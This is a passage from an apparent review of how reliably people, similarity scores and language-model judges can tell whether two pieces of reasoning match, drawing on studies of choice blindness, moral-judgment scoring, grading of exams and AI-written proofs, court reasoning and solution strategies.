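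Many participants went on to defend the reversed position. Three raters, who did not know the original ratings, judged transcripts of the explanations and found that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

This result is compatible with Sachs's finding that people notice changes of meaning, because her listeners were looking for changes and the people in the park had no reason to expect any. The experimenter also repeated the reversed opinion back to them ("so you do agree that…"), which made it seem more authoritative. A reader who is checking for mismatches should do better than someone who assumes the record is right.

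The study shows that people can readily produce coherent reasons for a position they did not choose. If someone gives different rationales on two occasions, they may have made up at least one of them on the spot. The study shows less about recognising reasoning than the experiments by Trouche and colleagues do, because its participants had given only a number before the switch and so had no earlier rationale to recognise.

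### Which earlier step did the model depend on?

Reasoning written by a language model can be hard to follow for other reasons. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found that people looking for errors in long chains of thought struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself, branched off or went back to an earlier point. Some people examined the initial plan, some looked at key assumptions or results, and others watched for repetition, so two people comparing the same long text with a reference could be comparing different parts of it.

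In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences a model relied on to write a particular sentence. By contrast, researchers who test faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt look for a cause of the model's answer. Levy and colleagues used reasoning by the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 easy school maths problems.

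To find the dependencies, they deleted one sentence that came before a target sentence, left all the others in place, and had the model write the next sentence again. They counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence only if the new sentence differed in meaning from the original target. They repeated this for each earlier sentence except the one just before the target. The model always chose its most probable continuation, so random variation could not cause a difference.

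Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Only one of the four had changed the target when deleted, and participants had to identify it. As a clue, they also saw the beginning of the sentence that replaced the target. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Scientific background, more education and more time spent on a question made no significant difference.

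Accuracy varied widely by model, with participants right on 37.8% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% of those about Qwen-3. Guessing would give about 25%, so for Qwen-3 people were probably following cues that led them away from the correct sentence. The 29% average therefore depends on the mix of models and might have been quite different with others.

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but most of these majority choices were wrong. Levy and colleagues give the accuracy of the majority choices as 42% in their abstract and 40% in the main text. Each of the 25 questions counts for 4 percentage points, so 42% is impossible and the correct figure must be 40%, or ten questions. The majority choices were still more accurate than individuals' answers.

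The answer key was based on ratings from another language model, which scored how similar each regenerated sentence was to the original in meaning and in its role in the solution. Levy and colleagues counted scores of 2 or lower on a ten-point scale as a change and scores of 8 or higher as no change, and excluded the rest. They checked 200 of the model's ratings by hand and found no errors. If those 200 were a random sample and the researchers judged them correctly, the model's error rate is probably below 1.5%, too low to explain the participants' scores. But the key covers only clear cases, and it depends on what the model counted as the same meaning.

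A bigger problem is that the answer key measures how deleting a sentence affects what the model writes next, which can differ from whether the target sentence uses the deleted information. In one question, the target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options stated the distance, but the correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that remark was deleted, the model instead began a sentence about what it should find first. Deleting the sentence with the distance did not have this effect, probably because the distance was also in the problem. In another question, most participants chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The target clearly uses this fact, but deleting the sentence made no difference because a later sentence repeats it.

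Participants who looked for the sentence that supported the target could therefore understand the argument perfectly and still get these questions wrong. The test shows that people are bad at predicting how a model's next sentence will change when an earlier one is deleted. This matters to anyone who treats the text as a record of how the model works, but it doesn't show that readers misjudge the reasons the text gives for its answer. The deletions may also have changed only the order of the model's steps. Levy and colleagues compared just the next sentence, so they could not tell whether the rest of the solution would have been the same.

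Researchers can avoid using a model as the judge by building the problems themselves. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses artificial school maths problems in which the researchers know every quantity and which others it depends on, so a program can check a model's written steps and identify why any are invalid. These known dependencies show what a valid solution must rely on, but not which of its own sentences the model used.

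## Expert scoring of reasoning against a key

A researcher who builds a maths problem knows what a valid solution has to use. Examiners rarely know this, so they write down in advance what good reasoning looks like and score each answer against this key. Some psychologists have scored moral reasoning the same way, although people don't agree on the answers to moral questions.

### Moral-judgment interviews

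The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought moral reasoning develops in stages, from avoiding punishment to applying general principles. To find out which stage someone has reached, an interviewer presents dilemmas and asks for reasons. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. The score depends on the reasons, because people at the same stage can disagree about what Heinz should do.

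*The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (Colby and Kohlberg, 1987) sets out the scoring system in two volumes. The criteria fill the second volume and are grouped under six issues: life, law, morality and conscience, punishment, contract, and authority.

A rater first sorts the interview by dilemma and then by issue. In the Heinz dilemma, reasons for stealing the drug come under life and reasons against it under law. Within each issue, the rater picks out separate "interview judgments", each consisting of something the person values and a reason for valuing it. The rater then looks in the manual for a "criterion judgment" with the same value and reason. A criterion judgment is a model reason assigned to a stage, with a description of the thinking behind it and examples of matching answers. If the interview judgment fits, the rater assigns it that stage. The rater then combines the st(age) scores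 into an overall score.

One person might say that Heinz should steal the drug because he would be lonely without his wife, and another might say he should because a good husband looks after his wife. Both reasons support stealing and fall under the life issue, but a rater would match them to different criterion judgments.

Trained raters agreed closely on the overall scores. In 1983, Colby, Kohlberg and two colleagues reported correlations between raters of 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the form of the interview. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement on individual matches, since two raters can match different passages to different criteria and still arrive at the same stage. The team also studied people from boyhood into their thirties, and correlations tend to be higher when the people scored differ widely. Two interviewees with the same score may have given different reasons, because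 the manual lists many criterion judgments for each stage.

Scores also depend on the edition of the manual. A researcher scored interviews with 70 high-school students using the 1979 edition, then scored them again several years later using the 1987 edition, which had more criterion judgments. The assigned level of moral reasoning changed for 48% of the students. Some of this may reflect inconsistency in the researcher's scoring, but the change in the manual probably accounts for much of it.

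Critics objected that the manual leaves out whole kinds of reasoning. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that Kohlberg's scheme undervalued reasoning about care and responsibility in relationships. John Snarey's 1985 review of studies from many cultures found moral judgments that had no counterpart in the manual, including some based on communal solidarity. If a reason matches no criterion judgment, raters leave it unscored or force it into the nearest one. They can do either consistently, so high agreement between raters would not reveal that the manual is missing a kind of reasoning.

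The method also takes a lot of work. *Adapting Kohlberg to Enhance the Assessment of Managers' Moral Reasoning* (Weber, 2015) proposed a simpler scoring system for interviews with managers. Elm and Weber compared the interview with the Defining Issues Test, in which people rate ready-made considerations. That test doesn't need raters to match reasons, but it measures which reasons people recognise as important rather than which ones they would give themselves.

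### Short answers and exam scripts

Teachers' keys are much shorter than Kohlberg's manual, and graders using them usually agree less. In 2011, Michael Mohler, Razvan Bunescu and Rada Mihalcea published a widely used collection of short answers by computer science students. Two graders marked each answer from 0 to 5. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were one point apart another 23% of the time. When they differed, the same grader gave the higher mark in about three-quarters of cases, so much of the disagreement was about how strictly to mark.

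*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a study of two calculus courses with nearly 800 students, reports that human graders also disagreed noticeably, especially about borderline or unconventional answers.

Longer answers give graders more to disagree about. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam for beginners in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts. The graders had a model solution but no scheme for allotting points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. Two graders picked at random would differ by less, about 2 points on average if the grades for each script were roughly normally distributed.

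Averaging several graders helps. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide in 1968, the reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that grades depend only on the essay. The reliability of an average follows from a standard formula, where n is the number of graders and r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

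For 17 graders, this gives a reliability of 0.96, as the study reported. Two graders would reach only 0.73, and exceeding 0.9 would take seven. Few schools can afford seven graders, so they try to make each grader more reliable.

According to Nagl, rubrics raise agreement most when they break the answer to a particular question into separate criteria and come with sample answers or training. Graders who share a rubric still differ in severity and read the same criterion differently. They also give higher grades to longer answers, neater handwriting and more legal jargon, and their grades shift towards any grade they have already seen. A second grade is therefore weaker evidence if the grader has seen the first.

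### Grading proofs written by AI

Since 2025, several teams have paid mathematicians to grade proofs written by language models. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges label 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. The judges were former competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad or had come close to qualifying, and they had the official solution where there was one. Two judges independently labelled about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. About 43% of all the proofs were correct, so kappa would be about 0.80 if the proofs labelled twice had the same share of correct ones.

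Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that judges made errors independently. This estimate may be slightly too low. After the first few hundred proofs, judges could see a language model's list of possible problems, and two judges who relied on the same list might miss the same error. Judges could also decline to grade proofs they found too convoluted, which probably removed some hard cases.

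Partial credit is harder to agree on. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts scored 435 proofs from 0 to 7, using reference solutions and a marking scheme for each problem. The scheme for one polynomial problem gives one point for simplifying the problem and two for each of three further steps. The experts first practised together to align their standards. More than one expert scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores on these were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

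Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, created 48 flawed solutions by planting errors in reference proofs. Two experts gave the same score to 58% of them and were within one point on 85%. Their weighted kappa, which weights a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point one, was 0.76.

In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem by choosing the rubric item that best described each part. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) compares two experts who graded 65 answers without a detailed rubric. *GTBench* (2026) reports kappas of 0.57 and 0.52 for two experts who assessed AI-written answers in graduate-level graph theory.

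| Study | Key | Decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Guidelines, and official solutions where available | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | Reference solution and marking scheme | Score from 0 to 7 | 87.5% within one point |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Reference solution and marking scheme | Score from 0 to 7 | 58% exact, 85% within one point |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | Rubric | Which description fits the solution | 86.7% |
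| *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* | No detailed rubric | Grade | 32.3% exact, 72.3% within one point |

Agreement was lowest without a detailed rubric, but the studies also used different problems and graders. None of them had people grade the same proofs with and without a key.

Ma and colleagues did run that comparison with model graders. OpenAI's o3 came within one point of the experts on 49.5% of proofs when it saw only the problem and the proof. This rose to 65.3% with a reference solution, 72.8% with a marking scheme, and 76.5% with both. All six models gained more from the marking scheme than from the reference solution. But the experts had used the same marking schemes, and o3 became less accurate when the researchers replaced them with newly written ones. A marking scheme therefore helps partly by showing how a particular group of graders divides the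 points. People would probably benefit in the same way, since a reference solution doesn't show how many points an incomplete proof should get.

The causes of disagreement fit this explanation. In a small study by Moore, which *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* cites, four professors graded six proofs and disagreed more about how serious a mistake was than about whether there was one. Dekoninck's judges worked from written guidelines on how many omissions a correct proof could contain, and most of their disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Guidelines can settle what counts as serious, but judges may still miss errors.

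Graders also agree less about what went wrong than about whether a proof succeeded. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests models on research-level problems, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained faulty logic.

### Do valid alternative routes lose marks?

A correct proof can have little in common with the reference solution. Most of the researchers told graders to allow for this. Ma and colleagues asked experts to use the marking scheme as a guide rather than a rigid checklist, and some of their schemes list alternative arguments. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) told their 48 experts to give full marks to any complete proof, whatever approach it took, but concede that their scores may undercount unusual valid proofs.

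There is little evidence on whether people follow such instructions. Ospanov and colleagues derived all their flawed solutions from reference proofs, so these solutions can't show how graders treat other methods. Researchers could test this by giving graders complete proofs that use different methods, mixed with flawed ones, and checking whether the unusual proofs receive lower marks.

Model graders can penalise a student for taking a different route. In the study by Mahinpei and colleagues, a model with access to the instructor's solution sometimes chose a lower rubric item because the student had taken another approach. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* gives the example of a task to show that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. One proof uses Dirichlet's theorem, an advanced result which implies that infinitely many primes leave remainder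 1 when divided by 6 and infinitely many leave remainder 5. An easier proof needs only one of these groups to be infinite, which must be true because every prime above 3 belongs to one of them. Adding 5 to each prime in the first group, or 7 to each in the second, gives multiples of 6. Feedback from gpt-4.1 described the easier proof as having significant gaps. Another model, o4-mini, accepted it, even though the key it had written for itself called for Dirichlet's theorem.

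German examination law addresses the same problem. Nagl explains that examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently, although a weakly argued solution can earn fewer points. They also may not deduct points again for later steps that went wrong only because of an earlier mistake. These rules protect candidates from an overly literal comparison with the model solution, and an overseer with a single reference would need similar rules.

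If graders follow these rules, their marks do not measure whether two pieces of reasoning are the same. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs that there are infinitely many primes use different reasoning, but both should receive full marks. Two students can also both score 5 out of 7 after making different mistakes. Good agreement on marks is evidence that experts can recognise sound reasoning, but they might agree much less on whether that reasoning matches the reference.

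*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) comes closer to that question. Pairs of coders recorded which strategies appeared in solutions to 30 maths problems, and agreed on 93.3% of their decisions, with a kappa of 0.865. However, the coders had often named strategies differently, and the researchers decided which names meant the same thing before calculating agreement, so these figures don't measure agreement on some of the hardest judgments about sameness.

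### Comparing a model's reasoning with a court's

Courts publish their reasoning, so researchers can use it as a reference. When someone complains to the European Court of Human Rights that a state has restricted their freedom of expression, the Court asks in turn whether the state interfered with expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

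Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases and asked it to assess them. One version of the instructions left out the four steps, another spelled them out, and a third had the model work out a procedure from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students compared 60 of the model's assessments with the Court's. They scored how fully the model had covered each step on a scale from 1 to 5, or gave it 0 if the step was missing.

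| Judgment | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a step occurred | 97% exact | Kappa 0.14 |
| How fully the model covered it | 87% within one point | Alpha 0.09 |
| How concise the assessment was | 91% within one point | Alpha 0.11 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the low figures in the last column to a narrow range of scores. Nearly every step occurred, and most of the other scores were 4 or 5, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance.

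This explains why kappa is low, but it doesn't show that the annotators could recognise a missing step. The published figures imply that only 13 of their 720 labels were "absent", spread over 11 of the 240 steps. Only one annotator marked the step as absent in nine of these cases, and two of the three did in the other two. The three never all agreed that a step was missing. When one annotator marked a step as absent, each of the others had done the same only about 15% of the time.

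The coverage scores have a similar problem. Their alpha of 0.09 means that two annotators' scores for the same step differed about 91% as much as scores picked at random from the whole set. When most scores are high, two scores will often be within one point of each other by chance. For example, if 45% of scores were 5, 40% were 4, 10% were 3 and 5% were 2, two scores picked at random would be within one point 82.5% of the time.

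The annotators may still be good judges of legal reasoning. If the model covered most steps about equally well, even excellent judges would have had few real differences to detect. Ospanov and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors to produce a wide range of scores. Their experts agreed within one point 85% of the time, about as often as the law students, but the experts' chance-corrected agreement was far higher. The scales and measures differ, so the comparison is rough. A better test of the law students would include assessments with a step removed or its argument weakened.

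Averages over many scores are more informative than single scores. All three annotators gave the highest average to assessments written with the four steps spelled out and the lowest to those written without them. The data therefore give some support to the ranking of the instructions, but little reason to trust one annotator's score for one step.

Raina and colleagues also had three language models score the assessments. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 for coverage, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable but not a valid substitute for people, but the students' average is too noisy to support such a firm conclusion. By the formula for averaging graders, three students with a reliability of 0.09 have a combined reliability of about 0.23.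 If the students' errors were independent, even a perfect judge would correlate with their average at only about 0.48.

The Court's reasoning is also an imperfect reference, because a mismatch with it can reflect missing information as well as poor reasoning. In a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner, the Court accepted that the interference was lawful because neither side disputed it. The model had not seen the parties' arguments, so it could not have given that reason. It suggested that the interference was unlawful, and its vague conclusion contributed to a low score.

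### The price of high agreement

The raters who agreed most closely had usually trained together. Kohlberg's raters studied a long manual, Ma's experts held practice sessions, and Dekoninck's judges began with a pilot in which two people graded about a third of 300 proofs. In the high-stakes exam systems Nagl describes, graders practise on the same scripts, and organisers also check later for drifting standards by slipping in scripts with known scores.

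Small units help because graders can judge one step at a time without deciding how to weigh a whole argument. The law students also had small units, with a reference for each, but their agreement on coverage, corrected for chance, was still poor. They might have done better with a key that described what separates a 3 from a 4, as a marking scheme does when it assigns points to particular steps.

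Expert scoring takes a lot of time. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports that 20 graders typically take two and a half days to mark about 350 physics olympiad scripts, or about seven scripts per grader per day. They often work more than 12 hours a day. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts spent more than 1,000 hours on roughly 1,300 proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof.

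Graders who tick items separately can also miss differences in how the steps connect. A key can prevent this by giving points for the connections, as the polynomial scheme does when it awards two points for deducing one fact about the coefficients from another. But whoever writes the key has to know in advance which connections matter, and a valid solution that uses a different method may not contain them.

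## Similarity scores and language models as judges

Experts needed about 45 minutes to grade one AI-written proof, so researchers who want thousands of comparisons use software. Some programs give each pair of texts a similarity score. Increasingly, researchers instead show both texts to a language model and ask it to judge them.

### How the methods work

The air and lungs rationales for why a whale is not a fish have the same grounds, so a method that detects shared reasoning should score them as more similar than the air and milk rationales.

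The oldest method counts shared words. One version divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. The air and lungs rationales share no words and score 0, while the air and milk rationales score 6/11, or 0.55. Counting pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams) lowers the second score to 4/11, or 0.36, but the wrong pair still scores higher. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in a new text also appear in a reference. ROUGE, from text summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference also appears in the new text. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) used both to score explanations, on the assumption that an explanation that shares more words with the reference is more likely to be good.

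A newer method compares embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in a. The result is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. For example, if the list were (3, 4) for the air rationale and (4, 3) for the lungs rationale, the similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. An embedding can reflect that cetaceans are whales and that lungs take in air, which word counts miss. But it also reflects topic, and all three rationales are about whales, so the air and milk rationales would probably score high too. BERTScore applies the same idea to single words,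 matching each word to the most similar word in the other text and averaging the similarities.

Entailment gives a stricter test. A program trained on natural language inference checks whether each text implies the other, and counts the two as equivalent only if both do. "Whales take in air, unlike fish" and the air rationale pass. The air and lungs rationales fail, because the air rationale implies nothing about gills and the lungs rationale doesn't mention fish. The method therefore works for finding texts with the same content, but it will miss many pairs that share only their grounds.

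A model judge receives both rationales with written instructions. Developers can tell it to ignore wording, or to check whether the discovery of lungfish would undermine both rationales. No other method lets them change the criterion so easily. But the judge has to resolve whatever the instructions leave open, and it may do so differently from a person.

### Scores against people's ratings

Most of the early evidence on similarity scores comes from researchers testing how good a program's explanations were. They scored how similar each explanation was to one a person had written, then checked the scores against human ratings.

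Similarity scores mostly matched people's ratings of explanations poorly. *e-ViL* (2021) compared scores with people's ratings of 3,566 explanations that models wrote for their answers about images. The highest correlation between any score and the ratings was 0.293, so that score accounted for about 9% of the variation in how people ranked the explanations. On the dataset with the most speculative explanations, BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that BLEU and BERTScore tracked ratings of grammar well, but not ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient or concise. People approved many explanations that had low BLEU scores. This happened less with BERTScore.

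Scores trained on human ratings did somewhat better. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) cites a finding that one such score, BLEURT, correlated distinctly better with ratings of explanations than BLEU did. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, still considered human evaluation almost necessary. The older scores remain in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports BLEU and BERTScore to indicate how plausible users would find explanations, although the best BLEU score for one of its models on one dataset was only about 10.6 out of 100.

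The raters in these studies judged whether an explanation was good, not whether it gave the same reasoning as the reference. A good explanation that gives a different reason from the reference deserves a high rating and a low similarity score. The low correlations therefore show that closeness to a reference is a poor measure of quality, but they do not establish whether the scores can detect the same reasoning in other words.

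### One gold explanation among many

Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, measured how much a program's score drops when it explains an answer in a valid but unexpected way. They used school science questions, each with a single "gold" explanation made of about six facts from a bank of about 9,000.

Three experienced science teachers rated how relevant individual facts were to each question. They considered 98.5% of the facts in the gold explanations relevant. They also found 80,600 other relevant facts, about four times as many as the gold explanations contained. On a four-grade scale, two teachers gave the same rating 61% of the time (kappa 0.46), partly because some teachers preferred fuller explanations than others did.

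Jansen and colleagues then scored three programs on 50 questions, both automatically and by hand. Under the automatic method, an explanation was complete only if it contained every important fact in the gold explanation. For the manual scoring, one of the researchers judged whether the facts led from the question to the answer without significant gaps. A teacher who also judged the explanations agreed with 89% of the researcher's verdicts about completeness.

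| How the program builds an explanation | Relevant facts, automatic | Relevant facts, by hand | Complete, automatic | Complete, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text | 53% | 82% | 10% | 44% |
| Ranks facts and takes the top eight | 72% | 93% | 36% | 72% |
| Fills in templates | 74% | 79% | 21% | 44% |

Automatic scoring understated relevance by up to 29 percentage points and completeness by up to 36. It also made the template program seem to produce complete explanations twice as often as the text generator, although the two were equal when scored by hand. The errors therefore don't cancel out when researchers only want to know which of two programs is better.

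One question is what will happen when people clear trees from land, and the answer is soil erosion. In the gold explanation, plant roots inhibit erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. In a program's explanation, tree roots decrease soil erosion, and clearing a forest means cutting down trees. The two have no fact in common, so the automatic method rated the program's explanation neither relevant nor complete. Yet both depend on roots limiting erosion, and most people would probably say that they share grounds. A better similarity method could correct the understatement when an explanation gives the gold reason using different facts, but not when it gives another valid reason.

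### Grouping answers by meaning

Programs now detect paraphrases much better than word counts did. Programs trained on ordinary paraphrases were less than 40% accurate on the sentence pairs in *PAWS*, in which the two sentences share most of their words. Training on pairs of the same kind raised accuracy to 85%. The programs had evidently relied on shared words because doing so worked on their original training data.

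Researchers now use equivalence judgments as a component of other measurements. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to estimate how uncertain a language model is. They ask the model the same question several times and group answers that entail each other. In its simplest form, the entropy depends on the share p of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

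If a model answers ten times that the capital of France is Paris, the answers form one group and the entropy is 0, however the wording varies. If the program wrongly splits them into two groups of five, the entropy rises to 0.69, which wrongly suggests that the model is uncertain. NoveltyBench, a benchmark from 2025, groups equivalent responses to count how many meaningfully different responses a model can produce for one request. The same mistake there would make a repetitive model's responses appear more varied than they are.

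*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) tested a model judge on this kind of task. The judge and two experts gave each of 100 lists of five responses a confidence score based on how the responses grouped by meaning. The experts settled their differences by discussion before their scores were compared with the judge's. The judge gave the same score as the experts 66% of the time and was within one point 91% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.79.

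### Matching an answer to a reference

Model judges come closest to people when deciding whether a short answer matches a reference. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three trained annotators scored the same 1,994 answers as matching a reference fully, partly or not at all. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.80, and 27 of the models agreed with the annotators about as well or slightly better.

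Newer models did not always match the annotators more closely. Scores from Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, had a correlation of 0.88 with the annotators' average, compared with 0.81 for the more recent GPT-5-chat. Correlation is not affected by consistent harshness or leniency, so Han and colleagues also checked kappa. Of the 36 models with a correlation of at least 0.80, 9 failed this second test.

| Study | What the judge decided | Judge with people | People with one another |
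|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Whether an answer matches the reference fully, partly or not at all | Kappa up to 0.81 | Kappa 0.80 |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) | Whether a response fits the correct answer or a given wrong one | Kappa 0.81 and 0.73 | Kappa 0.92 |
| *Beyond Case Law* (2026) | Whether a legal answer is correct, given the official one | 88.3%, kappa about 0.74 | Kappa 0.88 |

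In the second and third studies, people agreed with each other clearly more than they agreed with the judge. In *Beyond Case Law*, nearly all the judge's errors were rejections of answers that people accepted. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 3% of those that people rejected. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific, whereas people accepted them.

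References also omit some correct answers, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges shown only the reference give those answers low scores. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake.

Model judges also agree fairly well with experts when someone has broken the reference into points. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a model judge rated how well answers covered the teaching points in an expert's answer on a scale from 0 to 5, and its ratings agreed with those of experts at a weighted kappa of 0.66. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) asked Korean lawyers and ten models whether a model's reasoning covered particular legal issues and reached the right conclusion on each. The strongest models agreed well with the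 lawyers, but weaker ones agreed much less.

### Comparing chains of reasoning

Without a list of points to check, the judge has to compare two whole texts. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, studied the reasoning that models write when they answer the same question in different languages. They compared two automatic methods. One computes the cosine similarity of the complete texts. The other splits each text into steps, matches each step to the most similar step in the other text, and averages these similarities in both directions. Another score measures whether the matching steps come in the same order.

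Bilingual volunteers then read 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs of reasoning texts by Claude Opus 4.6, all with correct answers. They rated the reasoning in each pair as the same, partially different or substantially different. The first three rows of the table give correlations with these ratings.

| | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of whole texts | −0.07 | 0.03 |
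| Step-by-step similarity | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Order of steps | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Agreement among volunteers (alpha) | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The cosine similarity of whole texts was unrelated to people's judgments, probably because two correct answers to the same question share a topic, quantities and a conclusion, which dominate the embedding whatever the reasoning. Across all the models and languages, average cosine similarity was between 0.77 and 0.86. The problem also occurs without translation. When two models answered English questions and English rewordings of them, 41% to 60% of the pairs in the top quarter by cosine similarity fell outside the top quarter by step-by-step similarity. If the two scores were unrelated, the figure would be 75%, so they do overlap somewhat.

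Step-by-step similarity did better, but correlations around 0.4 are still modest. Some of the shortfall arises because the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another. Correcting for this raises the correlations to 0.47 and 0.49, so most of the shortfall must have other causes.

Sun and colleagues also gave the pairs to a model judge with the same instructions. It followed the volunteers' consensus less closely than the step-by-step score did, and it never used the label "substantially different".

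Andersson and Wang (2026) found a similar reluctance in their master's thesis, *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*. They picked 12 pairs of explanations with low cosine similarity from a larger set written by three models. Ten people rated each pair from 1 to 5 for similarity, and the average ratings ranged from 3.0 to 3.9. A model judge gave ten of the pairs a 4 and the other two a 5, so every pair would have counted as "same" under a threshold of 4. The two pairs it gave a 5 were the ones people had rated most similar, which would happen by chance only once in 66 times. The judge may therefore have ranked the pairs sensibly but scored them all too high.

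### Do two correct solutions share an approach?

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of people, similarity scores and model judges on the same reasoning. Lee, Kim and colleagues examined whether language models that seem to solve maths problems in varied ways really do. Variety is useful because a model can solve a problem several times and take the most common answer. Using this method, one small model answered 58.1% of problems correctly when its 16 solutions all followed one approach, and 64.9% when they covered four approaches.

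Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- *mathematical tools*, such as algebra or geometry
- *structural definitions*, meaning how the solution sets up the problem, for example by defining an auxiliary function or by substituting directly
- *representational viewpoint*, such as using coordinates or reasoning from the figure itself

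Suppose the problem is to find the value of c for which the line y = x + c just touches the curve y = x². One solution sets the two expressions equal and, because the resulting quadratic must have a single root, sets its discriminant, 1 + 4c, to zero. Another finds the point where the curve has the same slope as the line. Both give c = −1/4, but they use different tools. A third solution writes the quadratic in another form and then uses the discriminant, so it follows the same approach as the first.

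#### How far people agreed

The researchers chose 20 competition-style problems and made four pairs of model-written solutions for each, all correct throughout. They labelled two pairs for each problem as sharing an approach and two as not sharing one. The annotators, who didn't see these labels, were 17 graduate students with engineering-related degrees. Two of them independently labelled each of the 80 pairs.

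The two labels agreed on 80% of the pairs. About half the pairs were of each kind, so kappa is roughly 0.60. Agreement was 91% for algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, which would put kappa at about 0.8 for algebra and 0.3 for the other two areas. These percentages are consistent with agreement on 40 of 44 algebra pairs and 24 of 36 others. The difference is large, but it comes from only 20 problems. Lee and colleagues leave the cause to future work. Perhaps algebra solutions often have a recognisable main technique, while in geometry the annotators had to decide whether a new way of looking at the figure was a new approach.

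These figures may somewhat overstate performance. The researchers kept a problem only if they could find two pairs of each kind among its solutions, which probably removed problems whose solutions were hard to classify.

#### How setup and rewording mislead the scores

Lee and colleagues compared the human labels with bigram overlap and with the cosine similarity of embeddings. Both measures often gave lower similarity scores to two solutions with the same approach than to two with different approaches.

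One cause is shared setup. Most solutions to a problem restate its conditions, define the same variables and present the answer in the same format. The part that shows the approach can be quite small, so it has little effect on the scores. To measure shared setup, the researchers calculated what percentage of the correct solutions to a problem contained each word of a given solution. On the median problem, this percentage averaged 61%. Both scores were much worse at telling approaches apart on the half of the problems with more shared setup.

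Rewording has the opposite effect. The researchers reworded solutions but kept the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small changes left solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Rewriting the whole presentation as well made little further difference.

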